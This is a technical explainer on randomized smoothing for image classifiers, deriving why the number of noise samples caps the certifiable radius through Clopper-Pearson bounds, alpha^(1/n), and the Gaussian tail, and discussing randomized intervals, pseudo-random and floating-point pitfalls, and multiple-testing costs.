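# How the number of noise samples limits certified radii in randomized smoothing

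## What does randomized smoothing certify, and why does it need samples?

Randomized smoothing proves that small changes to an input cannot change a classifier's answer. It runs the classifier on many copies of the input, each with its own random noise, and returns the most common label. It then uses the size of the majority to calculate a certified radius, a distance within which no change to the input can alter that label. Because the number of copies is finite, the certified radius is limited even when every copy gets the same label.

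These proofs guard against adversarial perturbations, which are changes an attacker makes to an input to get a wrong label. A change too small for a person to notice can usually fool an undefended image classifier, and Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, write that modern classifiers still have this weakness. The usual measure of a perturbation's size here is its l2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every coordinate of the input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that a perturbation of l2 norm 1.0 could change one pixel by the full 255 brightness steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

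Many defences withstand the attacks known at the time, but stronger attacks have later broken most of them. A certificate covers every perturbation within its radius, including those that only future attacks would find. Certificates can be conservative, so an input without one may still be safe.

### The smoothed classifier and its guarantee

The starting point is any ordinary classifier f, the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ shifts every coordinate of the input:

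g(x) = the label c with the largest probability P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

The noise level σ is the same for all inputs. At σ = 0.5 a photograph looks heavily grainy, and the noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the large random changes drown out the small malicious one. For this to work, f has to label noisy images correctly, so developers usually train it on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that certified accuracy falls sharply when the training data are without noise.

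*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method and proved a first guarantee using tools from differential privacy, a theory about hiding single records in a database. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) proved a larger radius for the same noise. Cohen and colleagues then found the largest radius provable from the class probabilities alone.

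Their theorem needs one number. Let p_A be the top-class probability, the true probability that f returns its most common label on a noisy copy of x. If p_A exceeds 1/2, then g returns that same label at every input closer to x than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal CDF, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. The theorem holds for any f, regardless of its architecture or training. A slightly more general version also uses the runner-up label's probability, p_B, and gives R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). Setting p_B to its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, gives back the short formula. Cohen and colleagues found that the votes that miss the top label mostly go to a single runner-up, so the short formula gives a radius only a little smaller than the general one.

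For a given perturbation δ, the proof finds the worst base classifier f that is consistent with p_A. The noisy copies of x follow a Gaussian distribution centered at x, and f gives the top label to a region with probability p_A under this distribution. Moving the input to x + δ shifts the distribution, and the smoothed classifier keeps the label if the region's probability is still above one half. The worst f is therefore the one whose region has probability p_A under the original distribution and the lowest possible probability under the shifted one.

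To build that region, collect the points where the new cloud is thinnest relative to the old one, and stop when their mass under the old cloud reaches p_A. (This is the Neyman-Pearson lemma from the theory of hypothesis tests.) For two Gaussians of equal spread, the ratio of the densities at a point depends only on how far the point lies in the direction of δ. The region is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ, which makes the worst-case f a linear classifier. Since the region holds mass p_A, the boundary lies at distance σ Φ⁻¹(p_A) from x. A shift of length ‖δ‖ towards the boundary leaves the top label with probability

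Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ),

and this stays above 1/2 exactly as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σ Φ⁻¹(p_A). The same construction shows why nobody can improve the formula without knowing more about f. The linear classifier might be the real one, and it does fail just beyond R.

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman et al., 2019) gives a second derivation of the result, which is perhaps easier to remember. It uses Φ⁻¹ to convert the probability of the top label into standard deviations. As the input moves, the converted value can fall by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. The value starts at Φ⁻¹(p_A), and the label cannot change until the value reaches zero, which takes a distance of at least σ Φ⁻¹(p_A).

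The formula gives a radius of about σ when p_A = 0.84 and about 2.33σ when p_A = 0.99.

| p_A | Noisy copies with another label | R in units of σ | R at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.84 | 16 in 100 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 | 1.55 |
| 0.9999 | 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 1.86 |
| 0.99999 | 1 in 100,000 | 4.26 | 2.13 |

The radius grows without bound as p_A approaches 1, but slowly, and each additional nine in p_A adds less than the last. The radius is infinite at p_A = 1 because Gaussian noise reaches every part of the input space, so f can return one label with probability 1 only if it returns that label almost everywhere. As the table shows, large radii depend on distinguishing values of p_A such as 0.9999 and 0.99999. This is hard to do by sampling because the two values differ only in how often very rare events happen.

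### Why sampling is necessary

If f is linear, with f(x) = sign(w·x + b), then p_A equals Φ(|w·x + b| / (σ‖w‖)), and the theorem returns the exact distance from x to the decision boundary. There is no such formula for a neural network, where p_A is the share of the Gaussian distribution around x that falls inside the region with the top label. For a 224 × 224 colour image, that region lies in a space of 150,528 dimensions, and no known formula describes its shape.

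There is also reason to doubt that any efficient algorithm can compute the class probabilities of every network exactly. Baluta and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications*, prove that counting the inputs on which a network has a given property is #P-hard. This makes it at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, for which computer scientists expect no efficient algorithm. Their proof turns the formula into a network, with one unit for each clause and a final unit that checks whether all clauses hold. The proof extends to Gaussian noise if the first layer keeps only the sign of each coordinate and x is at the origin. The noise then produces every pattern of signs equally often, so the probability that the network outputs "yes" is the number of solutions divided by the number of patterns. An algorithm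 that computed the class probabilities of every network exactly could therefore count the solutions of every formula.

Hardness results concern the worst case. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) point out in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* that such results do not settle which problems can be solved in practice. Their algorithm splits the input space into boxes and computes guaranteed bounds on such probabilities. It takes an average of 21 seconds on a robustness benchmark for ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks. But those networks have only five inputs. Cutting the space of a 224 × 224 color image once along each coordinate would produce 2 to the power of 150,528 boxes.

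Each noisy copy of the input independently receives the top label with probability p_A, so the precision of a sampling estimate depends only on the number of samples and on p_A. The number of pixels and the size of the network affect only how much compute each sample takes. However, the observed share of votes for the top label can easily exceed p_A by chance, and a radius computed from it would then be too large. A valid certificate therefore needs a lower bound on p_A that holds with high probability.

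### The CERTIFY procedure

Cohen and colleagues call their procedure CERTIFY. With their standard settings it runs as follows.

1. Draw n₀ = 100 noisy copies of the input, run them through f, and take the most frequent label as a guess at the top class.
2. Draw a fresh set of n = 100,000 noisy copies and count how many of them, k, get the guessed label.
3. From k and n, compute a lower confidence bound on the probability of that label, with failure probability α = 0.001.
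4. If the bound exceeds 1/2, return the label and the radius σ Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The number n is the sample budget, and processing these samples takes almost all the computation. The third step usually uses the Clopper-Pearson bound, which comes directly from the binomial distribution. The bound is the value of p at which the probability of k or more hits in n samples is exactly α. If the true probability were lower, a count this high would be even less likely.

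The two draws must be separate because the label that wins the first vote probably had some luck, so its count there tends to overstate its true probability. Fresh copies remove this bias. The first draw can be small because a wrong guess doesn't weaken the guarantee. A wrong label's true probability is at most 1/2, so its lower bound exceeds 1/2 with probability at most α, and the procedure nearly always abstains.

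Later work has kept this design. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) uses the same pair of draws with a Clopper-Pearson bound to protect perceptual hashes, the compact fingerprints that software uses to recognise altered copies of an image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* gives 10,000 to 100,000 noisy copies per input as the typical requirement for tight bounds, but the smoothing baseline in Zargarbashi and colleagues uses only 2,000, with 50 for the label and 1,950 for the certificate.

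The parameter α limits how often CERTIFY returns a false certificate because of its random noise draws. If we run CERTIFY repeatedly with the same input, model and σ but new noise, at most one run in a thousand will return a label and radius for which the guarantee fails. This limit does not depend on the strength of the attacker. Once the lower bound is below p_A, the theorem covers every perturbation inside the radius with no further chance of error. Lecuyer and colleagues made the same distinction for their earlier guarantee, whose failure probability also comes only from the Monte Carlo estimate.

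The value of α applies to each input separately. On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, α = 0.001 allows up to ten false certificates on average. Cohen and colleagues derive a correction that turns the raw count of certified images into a valid lower bound for the whole test set. On 500 ImageNet images, the corrected and uncorrected curves almost coincide, and the main results omit the correction.

The certificate guarantees that g's answer stays the same within the certified radius, but nobody can evaluate g exactly. In use, a second procedure called PREDICT takes a vote among noisy copies of the input, often as few as 100, and abstains when the result is too close. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can sometimes bring the vote close to a tie, so that PREDICT abstains at a high rate. The certificate does not rule this out.

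### Three different radii

Three different quantities are called the "radius" in randomized smoothing. The true robust radius of g is the distance from an input to the nearest point where g's label changes. The exact-p_A radius is σ Φ⁻¹(p_A), which the theorem would give if p_A were known exactly. The sampled radius is what CERTIFY returns, σ Φ⁻¹ of the lower confidence bound on p_A.

For a linear base classifier with two classes, the true radius equals the exact-p_A radius. In general, the gap between them can be arbitrarily large. Cohen and colleagues give an example on the number line with σ = 1. Let f return −1 between −0.613 and 0.613, and +1 everywhere else. Wherever the noise is centred, it lands in the middle interval less than half the time, so g returns +1 at every point and its true radius is infinite. At x = 0, however, p_A is only 0.54, and the theorem certifies a radius of 0.1.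 A linear f with the same p_A fails at 0.1, so knowing p_A alone is not enough to certify a larger radius. More samples would not close the gap between the two radii, because it remains even when p_A is known exactly.

A larger sample budget can reduce the gap between the exact-p_A radius and the sampled one. Suppose p_A is 0.99 and 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies get the top label. The Clopper-Pearson lower bound is then about 0.989, and the radius drops only slightly, from 2.33 σ to 2.29 σ. Now suppose f returns the same label for every input. The true radius is infinite, and so is the exact-p_A radius, because p_A is 1. But the lower bound from n unanimous votes is α^(1/n), which is less than 1, so the sampled radius is finite for every n.

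## Why can n unanimous votes prove no more than alpha^(1/n)?

Suppose f labels 100 noisy copies of a photograph, and all 100 get the label "cat". The top-class probability p_A may well be 1, but the same result would occur 37% of the time if p_A were 0.99, about 6 times in 1,000 if it were 0.95, and about 3 times in 100,000 if it were 0.90. The votes therefore rule out low values of p_A but are consistent with a range of high ones.

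Where that range begins depends on the risk we accept. Each copy has its own independent noise, so if the true probability is p, all n votes agree with probability p^n. A lower confidence bound may exceed the true p_A with probability at most α. We can therefore discard a value p only if unanimous votes would have probability α or less under it. Every p with p^n above α remains compatible with the votes, and taking the n-th root shows that these are the values above

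α^(1/n).

For n = 100 and α = 0.001, α^(1/n) is 0.001^(0.01), or 0.933. At that failure probability, the most that 100 unanimous votes can prove is that f returns "cat" on at least 93.3% of noisy copies.

### The Clopper-Pearson bound at n out of n

CERTIFY computes the same number because it uses the Clopper-Pearson bound, which is the value of p at which the probability of k or more hits equals α. When all n votes are hits, that probability is p^n, so solving p^n = α gives a bound of α^(1/n).

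Software usually computes the same bound as the α-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, a form given by Lin and colleagues. When k = n, the cumulative distribution function is p^n, so the quantile is again α^(1/n).

The bound is also valid for other vote counts. It rises with the count k, so let m be the smallest count at which it exceeds the true p. The procedure overstates p only when the count is at least m. If the true probability equaled the bound for m, this would happen with probability α. Since p is lower than that bound, it happens with probability less than α. Unanimous votes give the highest bound that n samples can produce, because the bound rises with k.

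### Why no deterministic bound can do better

Cohen and colleagues describe α^(1/n) as the "tightest (to our knowledge)" lower bound for unanimous votes. A short argument shows that it is the tightest possible, at least among rules that always return the same number for the same votes.

Suppose some rule returns a number b greater than α^(1/n) when all n votes agree, and suppose the true top-class probability p lies between α^(1/n) and b. All n votes then agree with probability p^n, which is above α because p is above α^(1/n). Each time they agree, the rule returns b and overstates p. This happens with probability above α, so the rule is not a valid lower confidence bound.

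If a rule returns a lower bound of 0.95 after 100 unanimous votes, it will be wrong too often. When the true probability is 0.94, the votes are unanimous in about 2 runs out of 1,000, and the bound is wrong in all of those runs, which is about twice the allowed rate of 1 in 1,000.

The argument assumes nothing about what the rule returns for other counts, so returning a lower bound at 99 out of 100 does not allow a higher one at 100 out of 100. Recording the order of the votes does not help either, because n identical votes have only one order. The argument does require a guarantee that holds for every possible p. Someone who knew in advance that p_A could not lie between 0.933 and 0.95 could safely report 0.95, but randomized smoothing makes no assumption about f that would rule out those values.

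The proof covers only unanimous votes, which is all the sampling limit requires. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) states more broadly that Clopper-Pearson intervals are the shortest deterministic ones.

### The 6.9/n approximation and the rule of three

An n-th root gives little feel for the size of the bound. Writing it as an exponential helps:

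α^(1/n) = exp(−ln(1/α)/n) ≈ 1 − ln(1/α)/n.

At α = 0.001 the logarithm is 6.9, so the bound is about 1 − 6.9/n. After n unanimous votes, f might still return another label on up to 6.9/n of all noisy copies. For n = 100,000, that is about one copy in 14,500. The approximation is always slightly below the exact value, so it is safe to use, and the gap is negligible once n reaches about 1,000.

The failure probability α matters much less than the number of samples n because it enters only through its logarithm. Making α ten times smaller adds 2.3 to the numerator, ln(1/α), which gives 9.2/n at α = 0.0001, while making n ten times larger divides the whole term by ten.

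Statisticians know this formula as the rule of three. At α = 0.05 the logarithm is 3.0, so an event that never occurred in n trials may still have a rate of up to 3/n. If none of 1,500 patients in a drug trial has a certain side effect, the trial shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than 1 patient in 500 will have it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, dates the first discussion of the rule in the medical literature to 1975 and notes that regulators require it. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends the general formula to clinical researchers who want a level other than 0.05.

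The drug safety review also notes that the rule can overstate the frequency of an unobserved reaction, because the figure depends only on the number of patients. Randomized smoothing has the same problem. A base classifier with p_A = 1 and one with p_A = 0.999999 will nearly always produce 100,000 unanimous votes, and both then get a bound of 0.99993.

### Hoeffding's inequality and other substitutes

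Not every valid bound reaches α^(1/n). A common tool for averages of random samples is Hoeffding's inequality, which states that the observed share of votes exceeds p by t or more with probability at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this probability equal to α and solving for t gives the lower bound

observed share − √(ln(1/α)/(2n)).

For 100,000 unanimous votes at α = 0.001 this is only 0.9941.

| n, all votes unanimous | α^(1/n) | 1 − ln(1/α)/n | Hoeffding bound |
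|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 0.9309 | 0.8142 |
| 1,000 | 0.99312 | 0.99309 | 0.9412 |
| 10,000 | 0.999309 | 0.999309 | 0.9814 |
| 100,000 | 0.9999309 | 0.9999309 | 0.9941 |

When the votes are unanimous, the Hoeffding bound's distance from 1 shrinks as 1/√n, while the Clopper-Pearson bound's distance shrinks as 1/n. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any quantity between 0 and 1, so it allows for the largest possible spread, which for votes occurs at p = 0.5. Votes hardly vary when p is near 1, and a bound based on the binomial distribution accounts for this. About 1,200 unanimous votes with Clopper-Pearson prove as much as 100,000 with Hoeffding. Hoeffding would need more than 700 million votes to match Clopper-Pearson at 100,000.

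*Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) uses Hoeffding's inequality to keep a demonstration simple. The paper reports that with 100,000 unanimous votes and σ = 0.5, Hoeffding's inequality certifies a radius of 1.26, while Clopper-Pearson certifies 1.9.

Other substitutes overstate the radius. Inserting the observed share directly into the radius formula would turn 100 votes out of 100 into p_A = 1 and an infinite radius. Zargarbashi and colleagues call the statistical correction essential because a certificate without it is valid only in the limit of infinitely many samples. The textbook normal approximation also gives an infinite radius here, because its margin is proportional to √(share × (1 − share)/n), which is zero when the share is 1.

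*The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) gives the general argument for Clopper-Pearson, that its error rate never exceeds the stated α. Some regulatory authorities insist on exact intervals for this reason. The drawback is that the error rate is often well below α, and it falls to zero near p = 1.

### An exception that needs an extra coin toss

With n = 100 and a true p_A of 0.97, the Clopper-Pearson bound can never be too high, because it never exceeds 0.933. The user has accepted an error in one run out of 1,000, but the actual error rate is zero. Voráček found a way to use the allowed error, building on an interval that the statistician W. L. Stevens proposed in 1950.

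The method draws a random number W, uniform between 0 and 1, after counting the votes. The bound is then the smallest p above which

P(more than k hits) + W × P(exactly k hits)

exceeds α. Setting W = 1 gives back the ordinary Clopper-Pearson bound. After n unanimous votes the first term is zero and the condition becomes W × p^n > α, so the method returns

(α/W)^(1/n).

If W is at most α, no p below 1 satisfies the condition, so the method returns 1. Since W is at most 1, the result is always at least α^(1/n).

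It looks as if this must break the proof that nothing above α^(1/n) is valid, but that proof relied on the rule returning the same b after every unanimous vote. Here a bound that exceeds p takes two independent events. The votes must be unanimous, which has probability p^n, and W must fall below α/p^n. For any p between α^(1/n) and 1, the probability of both is

p^n × α/p^n = α.

Votes that are not unanimous cannot add to the chance of overstating p, because they give a bound of at most α^(1/n). The method therefore overstates p exactly as often as the user allowed.

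Voráček gives an example with n = 2 and α = 0.05, where the Clopper-Pearson lower bounds for zero, one and two hits are 0, 0.025 and 0.224. If the true p is 0.5, all three bounds are below it. Under the randomized method, two hits occur with probability 0.25, and the bound then exceeds 0.5 if W is below 0.2. The bound is therefore too high with probability 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, which equals α as intended.

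He also proves that the method is optimal. A good lower bound should exclude values below the true p, and no other valid method, deterministic or randomized, excludes any such value more often. The proof uses the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which also identifies the worst-case classifier in the radius theorem.

The gain for unanimous votes is usually small. In the 1 − 6.9/n approximation, W reduces the 6.9 by ln(1/W), which is 0.7 at the median draw and 1 on average. At n = 100,000, the median draw raises the radius from 3.81σ to 3.84σ. Larger gains require an unusually small W. For one unanimous input in 1,000, W is so small that the bound is 1 and the certified radius is infinite, which is false for any smoothed classifier that ever changes its answer.

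Statisticians have argued about randomized intervals for decades. Kabaila (2013), in *On randomized confidence intervals for the binomial probability*, sets out the usual objections. Two scientists who apply the same method to the same data will get different intervals because of a number that has nothing to do with the problem. He adds that many statisticians would want to take the known value of W into account, which leads back to a non-randomized interval. The bound (α/W)^(1/n) equals the Clopper-Pearson bound at failure probability α/W, so if α = 0.001 and a user sees that W was 0.01, the certificate is the one they would normally get at α = 0.1. *Two-sided confidence interval of a binomial proportion* (2021) also lists determinism as a desirable property of an interval procedure.

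For each n, the effect of the random draw on a randomized interval has a fixed minimum, whereas in simulation methods such as the bootstrap, more computing time makes the effect of the draws as small as one likes. For this reason Thulin (2014), in *On split sample and randomized confidence intervals for binomial proportions*, does not accept defenders' argument that randomness is everywhere in statistics, though he recommends Stevens's interval to anyone who wants a randomized one. With 2 successes in 10 trials, the draw can move the upper end of Stevens's interval by 23% of the interval's average length.

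The objection about differing results is weaker for randomized smoothing than for a clinical trial, because CERTIFY draws its own noise, so two runs can already disagree. Cheating is a bigger worry, because repeating the votes takes another 100,000 runs of the model, while redrawing W takes none. Someone who secretly drew W 1,000 times and kept the smallest value would have a 63% chance of an infinite radius on any unanimous input. Kabaila discusses a remedy that would apply here, in which a trusted website issues each random number and permanently lists it with the user and project.

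The extra randomness can instead come from the data. In 1987, E. L. Korn proposed deriving it from the order of successes and failures, so that everyone with the same record gets the same interval. According to Kabaila, k successes in n trials can occur in C(n, k) different orders. When k = n there is only one order, so Korn's lower bound is the ordinary α^(1/n). Exceeding this bound requires randomness from outside the votes.

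### What the proof assumes

The derivation assumes that the draws are independent, that the noise is Gaussian, that the computer adds it to the input exactly, and that f is deterministic. If any of these assumptions fails, the software will still report a radius no larger than the sampling limit, but that radius may not be a valid guarantee.

The probability of n unanimous votes is p^n only if the votes are independent. If a faulty generator produced every noise pattern twice, 100,000 votes would contain only 50,000 independent ones, and the correct bound would be 1 − 6.9/50,000. The noise patterns need to be independent only within a single input, so one set of 100,000 can serve a whole test set, as Voráček and Hein point out. Each certificate remains valid, although false certificates may then occur together.

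Computers usually generate noise with a pseudo-random generator, a deterministic formula whose output looks random. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, tampered with the default generator of NumPy, a widely used numerical library, and certified 500 CIFAR-10 images with n = 10,000 and σ = 0.25. One attack changed only the bit that sets the sign of each noise value, and its most extreme version made all the noise positive. Among images that kept their label under that version, 28% got a radius more than 1.5 times the original, and the largest increase was 81-fold. Since 10,000 samples cannot certify a radius above 0.8 at this noise level, the image with the largest increase had an original radius of at most about 0.01.

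A milder version of the attack was harder to detect but still inflated the radius by more than half for 9% of images. Three tests in the standard suite from NIST, the US standards agency, detected it reliably only on sequences of more than 100,000 bits, whereas NIST's recommended minimum for those tests is 100 bits.

Rounding can invalidate certificates even without an attacker. A computer stores numbers with limited precision, so it rounds the sum of pixel and noise, and different pixel values produce slightly different sets of rounded results. Voráček and Hein built a one-pixel classifier that detects this difference. At a pixel value of 210/255, all 100,000 votes agreed, and the standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26. But the smoothed classifier gave the other label at pixel value 0, which is only 0.82 away.

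The effect is stronger in images because the differences accumulate over thousands of coordinates. The radius theorem relies on the overlap between the noise distributions around two nearby inputs, and rounding can almost eliminate this overlap. Voráček and Hein constructed a classifier for a two-class version of CIFAR-10 that had 100% certified accuracy at radius 3, although every test image had an adversarial example within distance 1. Other certification methods have rounding problems too. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports adversarial examples inside the certified radii of linear models and of a network checked by a prominent verifier.

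These classifiers were designed to fail, and the evidence on other classifiers is reassuring. Voráček and Hein's fix rounds each noisy image to a fixed grid of pixel values and draws the rounded noise directly, using random integers and high-precision arithmetic. On the one-pixel example, it certifies a radius of only 0.6, which is correct. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, with a network trained on adversarial examples and σ = 0.25, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 60.0% with the fix and 60.2% without it. Generating the noise for the whole test set takes minutes.

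## How large a radius does a given number of samples buy?

When every vote agrees, CERTIFY's lower bound on p_A is α^(1/n), and n votes can't give a higher one. Putting that bound into the radius formula gives the sampling limit:

R_max = σ Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

No input can get a larger certified radius from n samples, whatever the base classifier. At α = 0.001 the limit takes these values.

| Samples n | α^(1/n) | Limit in units of σ | Limit at σ = 0.5 |
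|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.9333 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.99312 | 2.46 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.999309 | 3.20 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.9999309 | 3.81 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.99999309 | 4.35 | 2.17 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.999999309 | 4.83 | 2.41 |

CERTIFY needs at least ten samples to certify any radius, because it abstains when the bound is below one half, and nine unanimous votes give a bound of only 0.464.

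The first few hundred samples provide most of the radius. Going from 100 to 1,000 samples raises the limit on the certified radius by 0.96σ, while going from one million to ten million raises it by 0.48σ. With 1,000 samples, the limit is 65% of its value at 100,000, and with 10,000 it is 84%. At σ = 0.5, 100,000 samples can at best protect against an attacker who changes 1,000 pixels by 15 brightness steps each. Ten million samples raise this to 19 steps.

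### How many samples does a target radius need?

A budget n can certify a radius R only if α^(1/n) is at least Φ(R/σ). Taking logarithms and solving for n gives the smallest sufficient budget:

n = ln(1/α) / (−ln Φ(R/σ)).

| Target radius | Samples needed at α = 0.001 | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 40 | |
| 2σ | 301 | 7.5 times |
| 3σ | 5,114 | 17 times |
| 4σ | 218,000 | 43 times |
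| 5σ | 24 million | 110 times |
| 6σ | 7 billion | 291 times |

These are best-case figures, because they assume that not one vote goes to another label.

The entry for 4σ differs from a figure that often appears in the literature. Cohen and colleagues plot the limit against n and say that certifying 4σ with 99.9% confidence would take about 100,000 samples, and Dahiya and colleagues repeat the figure. The figure has the right order of magnitude, but the exact requirement is more than twice as large. If p_A is Φ(4), 100,000 votes are unanimous with probability 0.042, so certifying 4σ from that many votes requires an α of at least 0.042, which means at most 95.8% confidence.

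The summary table near the start of Cohen and colleagues' paper lists 19% of ImageNet images as certified at radius 2.0 with σ = 0.5. That cannot be right, because a radius of 2.0 is 4σ, and the limit with the paper's 100,000 samples is 3.81σ, or 1.91. The paper's detailed results show the 19% at σ = 1 and no images certified at radius 2.0 with σ = 0.5.

The same paper projects how certified accuracy on ImageNet would change with more or fewer samples. The projection keeps the 100,000 votes for each image and changes only the number of samples entered into the Clopper-Pearson bound, assuming that the vote shares would stay the same. For an image with unanimous votes, this is the most favourable assumption possible. A projection to ten million samples would give such an image a radius of 4.83σ. But its p_A might be 0.99999, since 100,000 votes would still be unanimous in 37% of runs at that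 value. About 100 of the ten million votes would then go to another label, and even the radius computed from the exact p_A would be only 4.26σ.

### Why does the limit grow so slowly?

The cause is the thin tail of the Gaussian distribution. Write r for R/σ. For large r, the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds r is close to

exp(−r²/2) / (r√(2π)).

The exact probability is the integral of the normal density over all t above r. If we multiply the density by t/r, which is at least 1 in that range, the integral becomes slightly larger and simplifies to the expression above.

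At the sampling limit, the tail probability equals 1 − α^(1/n), or about ln(1/α)/n. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for n gives

n ≈ ln(1/α) × √(2π) × r × exp(r²/2).

For a radius of 4σ, this gives 206,000 samples, about 5% below the exact figure. The exponential factor dominates, so the required number of samples grows roughly like exp(R²/(2σ²)). Raising the target radius from rσ to (r + 1)σ multiplies that factor by exp(r + 1/2), so the number of samples grows by a larger factor with each row of the table above.

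Solving for r instead gives

r² ≈ 2 ln n − 2 ln ln(1/α) − 2 ln(r√(2π)).

As n grows, the first term eventually outweighs the other two, so the limit grows like σ√(2 ln n). However, this expression is a poor estimate of the limit itself. At n = 100,000 it gives 4.80σ, while the true limit is 3.81σ, and at a trillion samples it is still about 10% too high. For practical sample sizes, the exact formula is just as easy to compute.

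Extra samples raise the maximum certifiable radius very slowly. The limit is 3.81σ with 100,000 samples, and doubling it to 7.62σ would take more than 500 trillion samples for a single input.

### How much does the failure probability matter?

The limit depends on α and n only through the ratio ln(1/α)/n. Reducing α from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ doubles ln(1/α), so it lowers the limit as much as halving n does, from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

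| Failure probability α | Limit for 100,000 samples | Samples needed to keep the limit at 3.81σ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.01σ | 43,000 |
| 0.01 | 3.91σ | 67,000 |
| 0.001 | 3.81σ | 100,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 3.74σ | 133,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.64σ | 200,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 3.60σ | 233,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.53σ | 300,000 |
| 10⁻¹² | 3.45σ | 400,000 |

Experiments agree. When Cohen and colleagues varied α on ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and 100,000 samples, certified accuracy hardly changed.

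A common objection to randomized smoothing is that it can certify an input that has an adversarial example. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) raise this objection in *LipNeXt*, where they present a network whose certificates hold with certainty, and add that lowering the error rate of smoothing would take significantly more noisy images. But for a fixed limit on the certified radius, an error rate of one in a million takes exactly twice as many samples as one in a thousand, and one in a trillion takes four times as many.

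Voráček notes that the width of a binomial confidence interval scales with ln(1/α)/n when p is very close to 0 or 1, and with the square root of that ratio otherwise. So even when some votes go to other labels, n must grow in proportion to ln(1/α) to keep the width fixed.

Doubling the number of samples still adds a lot of computation when the starting point is 100,000 runs of a large model. However, most of the computation is needed to certify a large radius, and very little to keep the error rate low. Hu and colleagues are right that the error rate never reaches zero, so no finite number of samples can give an absolute guarantee.

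### What does it cost to certify many inputs?

CERTIFY's α applies to each input separately. Suppose a user wants the probability of any error among the certificates for 10,000 images to be at most 0.001. Running CERTIFY with α = 10⁻⁷ on each image is enough, because the probability of at least one error is at most the sum of the individual error probabilities, which is at most 10,000 × 10⁻⁷ = 0.001.

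This reduces the limit for 100,000 samples from 3.81σ to 3.60σ, a drop of less than 6%. For a billion inputs, the same calculation gives α = 10⁻¹² and a limit of 3.45σ. The argument does not require the errors to be independent, so it also works when every image uses the same set of noise patterns.

A published accuracy figure needs less protection against false certificates, because a few of them barely change an average. Cohen and colleagues' correction leaves α at 0.001 for each image, so the radius limit stays at 3.81σ. It instead subtracts the expected share of false certificates, plus an allowance for chance variation, from the reported accuracy. For the corrected figure to hold with 99.9% confidence, the formula subtracts at most 0.24 percentage points for 10,000 images and 1.1 points for 500. Unlike dividing α, this correction assumes fresh noise for every image, because it relies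 on an inequality for sums of independent variables.

Dividing α also allows a second test on the same input. Voráček points out that a user who finds 100,000 samples insufficient cannot draw more and test again, because the first test has used up the allowed failure probability. A user who plans ahead can reserve half of α for each test. If all the votes agree, the first test certifies a radius of 3.79σ, and a second test on a total of 200,000 votes certifies 3.96σ. A single test planned with 200,000 samples would have certified 3.98σ, so the option to stop early reduces the radius by only 0.02σ.

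### Does a better model or a better rule raise the limit?

The limit depends on n, α and σ, but not on the model. For example, a classifier that gives every input the same label has an infinite true radius, while two linear classifiers whose boundaries lie 6σ and 5σ from the input have true radii of 6σ and 5σ. The probability that 100,000 votes are unanimous is 1 for the constant classifier, 0.9999 for the linear classifier with the 6σ radius and 0.97 for the one with the 5σ radius. CERTIFY returns 3.81σ whenever the votes are unanimous, so it usually returns the same radius for all three.

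The linear classifiers rule out any method that skips the estimate of p_A and converts the vote counts directly into a radius larger than 3.81σ. This limit holds even though any larger radius would also be true for the constant classifier.

Suppose a rule returns a radius R′ above the sampling limit whenever all n votes agree. Let an input lie at distance d from the boundary of a linear classifier, with d between the limit and R′. Smoothing does not move a linear boundary, so the true radius is d and R′ is too large. Each noisy copy keeps the input's label with probability Φ(d/σ), which is above α^(1/n) because d is above the limit. All n votes therefore agree with probability greater than α, so the rule returns a false radius with probability greater than the permitted error rate α.

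For an input 4.5σ from a linear boundary, a rule that certified a radius of 5σ after 100,000 unanimous votes would be wrong in 71% of runs.

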